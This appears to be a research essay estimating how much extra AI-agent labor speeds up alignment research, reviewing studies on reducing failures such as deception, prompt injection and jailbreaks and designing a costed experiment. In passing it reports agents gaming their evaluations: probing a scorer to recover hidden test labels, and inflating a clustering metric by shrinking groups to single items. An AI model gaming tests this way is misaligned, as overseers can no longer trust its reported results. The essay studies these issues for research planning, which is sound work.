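| B | 40 to 42 | 50 to 71 | 0.15 |
| C | 40 to 42 | 60 to 63 | 0.02 |

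Agenda A's curves are flat for both models, so it has probably run out of ideas or reached the maximum of its metric, though a third model could still find more ideas. In agenda B, the older model was the obstacle. The newer model's results prove that B had ideas left, and extra labor helps once a better model supplies it. Agenda C gains from the upgrade but not from more copies of either model.

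When Chen and colleagues restricted what agents could try on sycophancy, they produced a curve that was flat for lack of ideas. One team could use only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, but with any training data it chose to build. It proposed more methods than any other team in the comparison but never closed more than 4.5 percent of the headroom. Another team could also use self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own output probabilities, and reached 18.7 percent. An unrestricted team reached 26.4 percent. Each figure comes from one run, but the gaps are large. A model that never thought of self-distillation might get stuck near 4.5 percent even without restrictions, and its curve would make sycophancy look almost impossible to reduce.

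The plateau in ResearchGym had a similar cause, since researchers had already published a better method for each task.

A good reply to the objection is that a funder will spend its next budget on labor from the models available now, so their elasticity is the one that matters for that budget. Measuring several agendas under one model would show where that model's labor achieves most. An upgrade can change the return to labor more on some tasks than on others, so the ranking could change with the next model. Someone would therefore have to repeat the comparison after each major release.

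### Ten alignment failures under one agent model

The August study by Chen and colleagues is the nearest thing to such a comparison, since teams of the same size, using Claude Opus 4.8 and the same scaffold, worked on ten problems:

| Alignment failure | What the target model does wrong | Target model | Methods tried | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | Qwen3.5-2B | 44 | 96% |
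| Deception | States what it knows to be false when pressured | Gemma-2-2B | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in its data | Qwen3.5-2B | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | Phi-4-mini | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B | 170 | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | Phi-4-mini | 209 | 57% |
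| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently without knowing | Olmo-3-7B | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Defers to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 221 | 26% |

The percentages show how far one team got on each problem, but they don't show how much further a larger team would have got. Trying more methods even went with closing less headroom (rank correlation −0.79), presumably because the rules let runs stop early.

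The percentages also don't rank the failures by difficulty. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose the usable open model with the most room to improve, so the target model varies as well as the problem. The benchmarks also differ in how close to a perfect score anyone could get. Sycophancy comes last partly because the winning method made little progress on one of the three sycophancy benchmarks. It closed 67.7 percent of the headroom on one benchmark and 33.3 percent on another, so a geometric mean of 26.4 percent implies less than 10 percent on the third. The ordinary average would be about 36 percent.

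The curves of score against time could reveal more about labor. On average, the teams had reached about 80 percent of their final score after a quarter of their attempts. Quadrupling the number of attempts therefore multiplied the score by 1.25, an elasticity of 0.16. Calculating the elasticity separately for each failure would show where scores were still responding to effort. The best interval to use would be one that all ten runs contain, such as the 10th to the 40th method. The results would still combine the effects of labor and experiment compute, and would include some lucky scores.

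Chen and colleagues also report how long the agents took to beat the best human idea, from 14.5 hours on jailbreaks to 2.8 on prompt injection and zero on reward hacking. These times depend heavily on how good the human ideas were. On three of the seven failures with human ideas, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Excluding these three raises the average time from 6.4 hours to 8.6.

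The choice of target model can matter as much as the choice of problem, as the two week-long searches on larger models show. The table uses the best accepted score at each point, from the appendix by Chen and colleagues:

| Target model | 2 hours | 1 day | 7 days | Elasticity, 2 hours to 1 day | Elasticity, 1 to 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 11.19 | 17.13 | 21.61 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
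| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.18 | 20.19 | 38.66 | 0.63 | 0.33 |

With the same agents, scaffold and list of behaviors, the return to running longer was about three times as high for Qwen as for GLM. A ranking of alignment failures would therefore partly reflect differences between target models unless the experimenter tested every failure on the same set of models.

GLM's curve is also low for an unusual reason. Chen and colleagues rejected any version of the model that refused significantly more harmless requests than the original did. The best rejected version scored 48.02, more than twice the winner's score, and 69 of the 73 rejections involved refusing too much. The agents could get higher safety scores, but not without making the model less helpful. The same agents with the same ideas would have produced a different curve under a different rule about acceptable side effects.

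### A weaker agent aligning a stronger model

Chen and colleagues' test with Claude Sonnet 5 suggests that agents can sometimes contribute to an alignment agenda before they are as capable as the systems they study. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, slightly below the early version of Opus 4.8 that it had to align. That version had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. If an agenda does require equally capable agents, current labor is of little use to it.

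Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65 percent of the safety gap on the Petri audit, slightly less than the released model's 72 percent. Anthropic describes this solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure.

The result is encouraging for work that an automatic audit can score, because a slightly weaker agent made most of the available progress. But the comparison favors Sonnet 5 because it optimized against the same kind of audit that measured its success, while production training has many other aims. The capability gap was also only two points, so the test is weak evidence about aligning a much more capable successor.

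### Whether the methods work elsewhere

An agenda makes progress only if its methods work outside the task where agents found them. Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading April methods in Anthropic's production training system, on Claude Sonnet 4. The method had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, but in production it raised the held-out score by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. It needs the untrained model to have fairly clear preferences between two replies, and the model's preferences on the production data were too weak. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of eliciting those preferences would have helped.

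Two April methods had mixed results when moved from chat preferences to other small tasks, checking mathematics and checking computer code. The best method worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics.

The August methods transferred better. Chen and colleagues applied them to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the originals, and the gains on the held-out benchmarks persisted. The two results are compatible because the April test changed the model, the data and the training system together, while the August test changed only the model. The largest model in the August test had only 14 billion parameters.

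As with the flight-delay programs, a loss in transfer lowers the elasticity only if the methods that took more labor lose a larger share of their gain. There is some evidence that August's top methods did. Chen and colleagues ran the Petri audit on methods from different parts of two leaderboards, with lower ratings being safer:

| | Untrained model | Method near the middle | Winning method |
|---|---|---|---|
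| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Deception | 7.5 | 5.4 | 5.7 |

Almost all the audited improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. The labor that took agents from there to the top raised their benchmark scores, and therefore the measured elasticity, but made little difference to the audit results. Chen and colleagues leave the question open because they audited only four methods for each of the two failures.

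Optimizing a single benchmark can produce progress that doesn't transfer. When a team was scored on one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9 percent of the headroom there, but only 2.0 and −11.9 percent on two other prompt-injection benchmarks. We could learn almost nothing about prompt injection in general from the elasticity on the first benchmark, however precisely we measured it.

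In the main runs, all ten winning methods also made the target model worse at following instructions, in several cases by around 10 points. The safety score did not measure this, and the methods passed the capability check because it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

### The work that people still did

In August, people chose the ten failures, the target models and the rules, and they built the evaluations. Before accepting a benchmark, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. After the April study, Wen and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research was moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

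A human step of fixed length limits how far agent labor can speed up an agenda. Suppose a project takes ten weeks. People spend two of them choosing the problem, building the evaluation and checking the result, and agents spend the other eight searching for a solution. The agents' part has an elasticity of 0.30, so ten times the labor halves its length. The elasticity of the whole project is then:

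project elasticity = 0.30 × (agents' weeks / total weeks)

| Agent labor | Agents' part | Whole project | Speedup | Project elasticity at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 weeks | 10 weeks | 1 | 0.24 |
| 10 times | 4 weeks | 6 weeks | 1.7 | 0.20 |
| 100 times | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 2.5 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 times | 1 week | 3 weeks | 3.3 | 0.10 |
| Unlimited | 0 weeks | 2 weeks | 5 | 0 |

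The human share of the work can reverse a ranking of agendas. If the agents' part of one agenda has an elasticity of 0.50 but people do 60 percent of the work, the whole project's elasticity is 0.20. If the agents' part of a second agenda has an elasticity of 0.30 and people do only 10 percent of the work, the whole project's elasticity is 0.27. A funder who compared only the graded parts would wrongly choose the first agenda.

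Overlapping projects delays the limit but doesn't remove it. If people prepare the next project while agents work on the current one, the agenda's elasticity stays at 0.30 until the agents' part takes only two weeks, at about 100 times the original labor. After that it falls to zero, because people can't prepare projects any faster. The limit could come sooner if more agents produce more results for people to check.

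Better tools could shorten the human step. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim et al., 2026) describes twelve weeks of automated research on two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system. In one part, people had to redirect the search between runs. In the other, a critic agent did this instead, reading the history whenever progress stalled and proposing a new direction.

Choosing the metric was harder to delegate to the agents. In the first part, they were supposed to sort books into useful groups, but they found they could raise the score by making the groups smaller, until many held a single book. Chandran and colleagues had to restrict the design and add another measure. Even then, none of the 15 runs met all three criteria at once, and the agents never questioned whether the targets were achievable.

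### Research without a score

Some alignment work, such as judging whether an honesty test on a small model is relevant to a much larger one, has no agreed metric. People disagree about how much of this work can be automated, which affects how useful an elasticity measured on graded tasks is.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is fairly hopeful that we can. Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which people can judge much as they judge ordinary science, from conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about the argument. Agents could do a great deal of empirical research first. Some of it would test ways of evaluating AI research, which would make conceptual research safer to automate. If this is right, an elasticity from one graded task understates the value of labor, because empirical work also raises the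 return to later labor on ungraded problems.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more worried. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, they argue that automated research could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for.

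Correct papers can mislead too if their uncertainties are correlated. A hundred papers by copies of one model, for instance, may all depend on the same doubtful assumption. If the errors of any two papers have correlation r, then n papers carry as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

With a correlation of 0.3 between papers, ten papers contain as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred contain as much as 3.3. If ten times the labor increased output from ten papers to a hundred, the elasticity would be 1 measured by the number of papers, but only 0.08 measured by the information in them. A reviewer who treated the papers as independent would become far too confident.

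The main question is whether graded research can produce trustworthy ways to judge ungraded research. Carlsmith thinks it can help a lot. Bowkis and colleagues reply that researchers can't confirm that skill on easily checked tasks carries over to a harder task unless they have some way to evaluate the harder one. They suggest experiments on tasks that experts can check but non-experts can't, and on finished projects whose results the agents haven't seen. These experiments would also produce scores for some currently ungraded work, so researchers could measure its labor elasticity.

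*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment much like the one with finished projects. The team gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model fees and separate credit for experiments.

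The agents did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments, and made some minor findings that interested the authors. But the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, unconvincing tests. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Automated reviewers kept criticizing the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying something new.

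More labor of the same quality seemed to achieve very little. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The six days included a 24-hour extension, but both papers were still rated as rejections. Kirgis and colleagues tentatively think more time or money would not have changed the outcome, but more reasoning might have, since earlier runs with reasoning turned off were worse. When they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

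This looks like a limit of the agents more than of the research questions, because the papers' authors had made progress on the same questions, although they had spent months on them and used far more computing. They also knew an AI had written the papers they were grading. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, which could have influenced the design. Two projects are too few for a general conclusion, and stronger models have come out since.

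Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research of this kind. A version of their paper has the narrower title *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

Comparing several models on open problems would show whether better agents make more use of the labor they are given. *Into the Unknown* (2026) tests nine agents, including Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5, on open scientific research problems. Most run in their own developers' software, so the scaffold often changes with the model. In early trials, agents often stopped before completing a submission, so the researchers relaunched each agent until it judged its own work complete. Without relaunching, extra hours in the budget would often have gone unused, and a low elasticity would have reflected how soon the agents stopped.

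## An experiment that would isolate labor, with its precision and cost

An experimenter could measure labor elasticity separately from the effect of a model upgrade for a few hundred thousand dollars. Nobody has run the illustrative design below, and its figures are assumptions unless they come from a named study.

The task comes from the August study by Chen and colleagues, in which agents tried to make a small open model less sycophantic. The best method from a team of five closed only 26 percent of the headroom, so a much larger team would still be well below the ceiling.

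### The design

1. Two models do the research, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their effort setting never changes. Other sampling settings stay at their defaults, because newer Claude models reject changes to settings such as temperature, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.
2. Each model works in teams of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 agents. This makes ten combinations, or cells, with five independent runs in each.
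3. Every run lasts 48 hours, even if the scores stop improving.
4. Every team has the same pool of eight GPUs, and any agent can use any free GPU.
5. The scaffold is the same in every run. The experimenter tunes it beforehand on a different problem, using both models.
6. Agents have a stored literature survey but no web access, because they could otherwise look up August's published methods.
7. Each team submits one final method. The experimenter retrains the target model with it and scores the result on 1,000 questions from a dataset the agents have never seen. Output is the share of headroom closed.
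8. The runs take place in random order, so that an outage or a change in the models' service doesn't affect only one cell.

The fixed pool would not work with August's scaffold, in which each agent trained one method at a time. A team of five typically tried about 150 methods, or 30 per agent, with half an hour of training for each. A lone agent would therefore keep even one GPU busy for only 15 of the 48 hours. Adding a second agent would roughly double the number of experiments, so the result would again combine the effects of labor and compute. Agents in the new experiment must be able to submit several methods at once, and the experimenter should check in a trial run that a lone agent can keep all eight GPUs busy. The experimenter should also record the tokens and GPU-hours each team uses, much as Deng and colleagues recorded real costs separately from the number of iterations.

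The final test needs a new dataset because agents can exploit one they can query. In April, agents found some of the hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues also found that methods exploiting patterns in the mathematics and coding data still did well on test questions from a different source or difficulty level.

The test also needs many questions. Suppose the untrained model scores 50 percent and the winning method raises this to 65 percent. With 200 questions, about the size of August's benchmarks, the standard error is 3.4 points, or 22 percent of the gain. With 1,000 questions, it falls to 10 percent of the gain.

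### The regression

The analysis fits the earlier equation with an interaction term to all 50 runs:

log(output) = a + c · M + e · log(N) + j · M · log(N) + noise

N is the number of agents, and M is 0 for Opus 4.6 and 1 for Opus 4.8.

- a is the expected log output of one Opus 4.6 agent.
- c is the effect of the upgrade on an agent working alone, since log 1 is zero. A value of 0.34 would mean 40 percent more output.
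- e is the labor elasticity with Opus 4.6, and j is how much higher it is with Opus 4.8.

For a team of N agents, the upgrade raises log output by c + j · log(N). Because the pool is fixed, e and e + j are labor elasticities rather than estimates of λ. If a team closes no headroom, its output is zero and the log is undefined, so the experimenter has to decide before the first run how to score that result.

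### How precise the answer would be

The standard error of each model's elasticity is:

σ / √(r · Σ(log N − mean log N)²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of log output between identical runs, r is the number of repeats, and the sum covers the five team sizes. The sum is 4.80, so with five repeats and a σ of 0.3 the standard error is 0.3 / √24.0, or 0.06.

| Quantity | Standard error if σ is 0.3 | If σ is 0.6 |
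|---|---|---|
| Each model's elasticity | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Difference between the elasticities | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Effect of the upgrade on a team of four (log output) | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Elasticity from teams of four and eight only | 0.27 | 0.55 |

A σ of 0.3 means that a typical run is about 35 percent above or 26 percent below the middle of its cell. This is plausible, since the scores of Wang and colleagues' ten-agent teams on the groundwater task had a standard deviation of about a quarter of their average. But it may be too low for sycophancy, where Chen and colleagues' results varied more between repeats of one condition than between scaffolds. A few trial repeats would show which column of the table applies.

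With the smaller σ, an estimated elasticity of 0.30 would have a 95 percent interval of about 0.18 to 0.42. That interval would exclude the 0.46 that came from confusing labor with a new model in the invented two-study example. The experiment is much weaker at detecting an interaction, which here means a difference between the models' elasticities. It would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.24. The two GLM models differed by only 0.06, and detecting a difference that small would take about 80 repeats per cell.

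Most of the precision comes from the wide range of team sizes. With only four and eight agents, the standard error would be 0.27, too large to distinguish a true elasticity of 0.30 from zero. Even if all 25 of a model's runs used those two sizes, the error would be 0.17. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say their runs of one and two agents likewise give "little leverage" on the effect of team size. The middle sizes add less precision than the extremes, but they can show whether the gains stop. The elasticity from four agents to sixteen would have a standard error of 0.14, small enough to detect a complete stop but not a slight slowdown.

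### Why hourly scores are not extra runs

Hourly scores from the same run are correlated because a lucky idea in, say, the fifth hour raises every later score. If any two of a team's 48 hourly scores have a correlation of 0.9, all 48 together carry as much information about the cell's average as 1.1 independent runs. Treating them as 48 independent observations would give a standard error of 0.009 instead of 0.06.

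Deng and colleagues' formula has a milder version of this problem. They fitted it to 24 combinations of model and depth, but each model's three scores come from the same continuous runs, so there are only eight independent curves.

Agents on one team are not independent observations either. Wen and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in their measure of idea diversity by resampling individual agents, even though the agents read one another's findings. A second team with the same instructions might have settled on quite different ideas. Each run should therefore contribute one final score to the regression, however many agents it uses or hours it lasts.

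### Why one task is not an agenda

All 50 runs on sycophancy would measure the elasticity for sycophancy. If the true elasticity varies between tasks with standard deviation t, and each task's estimate has error s, the average over T tasks has a standard error of:

√((t² + s²) / T)

The last six days of Chen and colleagues' week-long searches gave two elasticities, 0.12 and 0.33. Their standard deviation, 0.15, is a reasonable guess for t. Five repeats on one task would then estimate the agenda's average elasticity with an error of 0.16, nearly all of it from the choice of task. With the same number of runs, one repeat on each of five tasks would reduce the error to 0.09.

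So the same budget should go to one task if the aim is to learn how a particular system behaves, and be split across several tasks if a funder wants to learn about an agenda.

### What it would cost

One repeat of all ten cells needs 31 agents for each of the two models for 48 hours, or 2,976 agent-hours. At April's price of $22 per agent-hour, that is about $65,000, and five repeats cost about $330,000. Teams of 16 account for just over half of the cost. Five repeats with human researchers would cost $2.2 million at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid. People also can't start again with no memory of their previous attempt.

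April's price includes experiment compute, so using it would make GPU costs rise with the number of agents, which doesn't happen with a fixed pool of GPUs. The next table instead combines August's model fees of $4 per agent-hour with a GPU price of $3.50 an hour, the rate implied by the Athanor campaign's costs.

| Experiment compute | One repeat | Five repeats |
|---|---|---|
| April's rate, rising with team size | $65,000 | $330,000 |
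| Fixed pool of 8 GPUs | $25,000 | $127,000 |
| Fixed pool of 16 GPUs | $39,000 | $194,000 |
| Fixed pool of 32 GPUs | $66,000 | $328,000 |

A fixed GPU pool also narrows the cost gap between large teams and a lone agent. At April's rate, a team of 16 costs 16 times as much as a lone agent. With eight shared GPUs, it costs 2.9 times as much, about $4,400 compared with $1,500, because the lone agent occupies the whole pool for two days. Large teams may cost even less, since agents that wait longer for a GPU use fewer tokens per hour.

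### Cheaper designs

Four cheaper designs are possible. The table ranks them by how directly they measure the labor elasticity of an agenda:

| Design | What it identifies | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly assign team sizes to problems | Average labor elasticity with one model | $65,000 |
| Rerun an old model at the new scale | The old model's elasticity on one task, and the effect of the upgrade | $18,000 |
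| Resample stored independent runs | The return to repeating a run and keeping the best | Almost nothing |
| Regress published results on labor and a capability index | Often nothing reliable | Almost nothing |

Random assignment of team sizes comes first because it estimates the return to labor across an agenda with a current model. Each of August's ten problems would get one team, with two problems at each of the five sizes. The assignment has to be random because researchers would otherwise tend to put their largest teams on the hardest or most promising problems. With one model, this takes 2,976 agent-hours, the same as a single repeat of the full experiment. August's results for the ten problems have a standard deviation of 0.41 in log output, so the standard error of the elasticity would be about 0.13. This design would not show whether a different model has the same elasticity.

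Rerunning an old model fills a missing cell of the crossed design. In the hypothetical two-study example, running the old model for 800 hours would cost $17,600 at April's rate. With one run in each cell, the old model's elasticity would have a standard error of 0.20. The two Anthropic studies don't share a task, so running Opus 4.6 on August's problems would measure only the effect of the upgrade.

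Resampling needs only the final scores of existing runs. Chen and colleagues have 30 runs without human guidance, including seven on jailbreaks, six on deception and five on reward hacking. Seven runs are enough for a rough best-of-two or best-of-three curve, which would give larger teams a baseline to beat.

Regressing published results on labor and a capability index avoids the cost of the full experiment, but it separates their effects poorly when labor and capability rise together. If their correlation is ρ, the standard error of the labor elasticity is 1/√(1−ρ²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At 0.974, the correlation in the data for the United States economy, the standard error is 4.4 times as large. At a correlation of 1, the elasticity has no unique estimate.

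Errors in the capability index then bring the bias back. If the index measures true capability with an error variance of v, as a fraction of the true variance, the share of the original bias that remains is:

v / (1 − ρ² + v)

With a v of only 0.1 and the same correlation of 0.974, 66 percent of the bias remains. In the invented two-study example, this correction would remove only about 0.05 of the 0.16 that the new model added to the elasticity. General indexes could easily measure research skill with larger errors than this.

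### Getting access to the old model

The full experiment needs both models at the same time, and companies regularly withdraw old ones. As of early December 2026, Anthropic lists Opus 4.6 as active and plans to retire it no sooner than February 5, 2027. The earliest retirement date for Opus 4.8 is May 28. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models, and some cloud partners set their own retirement dates.

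Fifty runs of two days each would take 100 days on one pool, which could be too long. Finishing all the Opus 4.6 runs first would take only 50 days, but any later change in the service would then look like an effect of the upgrade. Using two identical pools and mixing the models on both would be better. This would also take 50 days and use no more GPU-hours.

Any model that grades the work must stay available too. In August's Petri audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the scenarios and judged the responses, and it could be retired as early as February 17. If the judge changed during the experiment, the scores before and after might not be comparable.

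OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, three months for specialized variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. GPT-5 and o3 shut down on December 11, 2026. The agent in ResearchGym ran on GPT-5, so after that date nobody will be able to extend those runs with the original model through OpenAI's standard service, though some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity. Short-lived previews are a particular problem for research, and both Gemini models in the AIRA2 experiments were previews.

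According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retires models because keeping them publicly available is costly and complex. The company acknowledges that retiring them limits research. It has committed to preserving the models' weights and hopes to make past models available again, but has set no date. Until then, perhaps only Anthropic's staff can fill in a missing cell for a retired Claude model.

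Outside researchers can avoid the problem by using open models, such as the Qwen3.8-27B that Wang and colleagues used, because they can keep a copy indefinitely. Those who need closed models should run the old model at the new scale as soon as its successor comes out, while both are still available.
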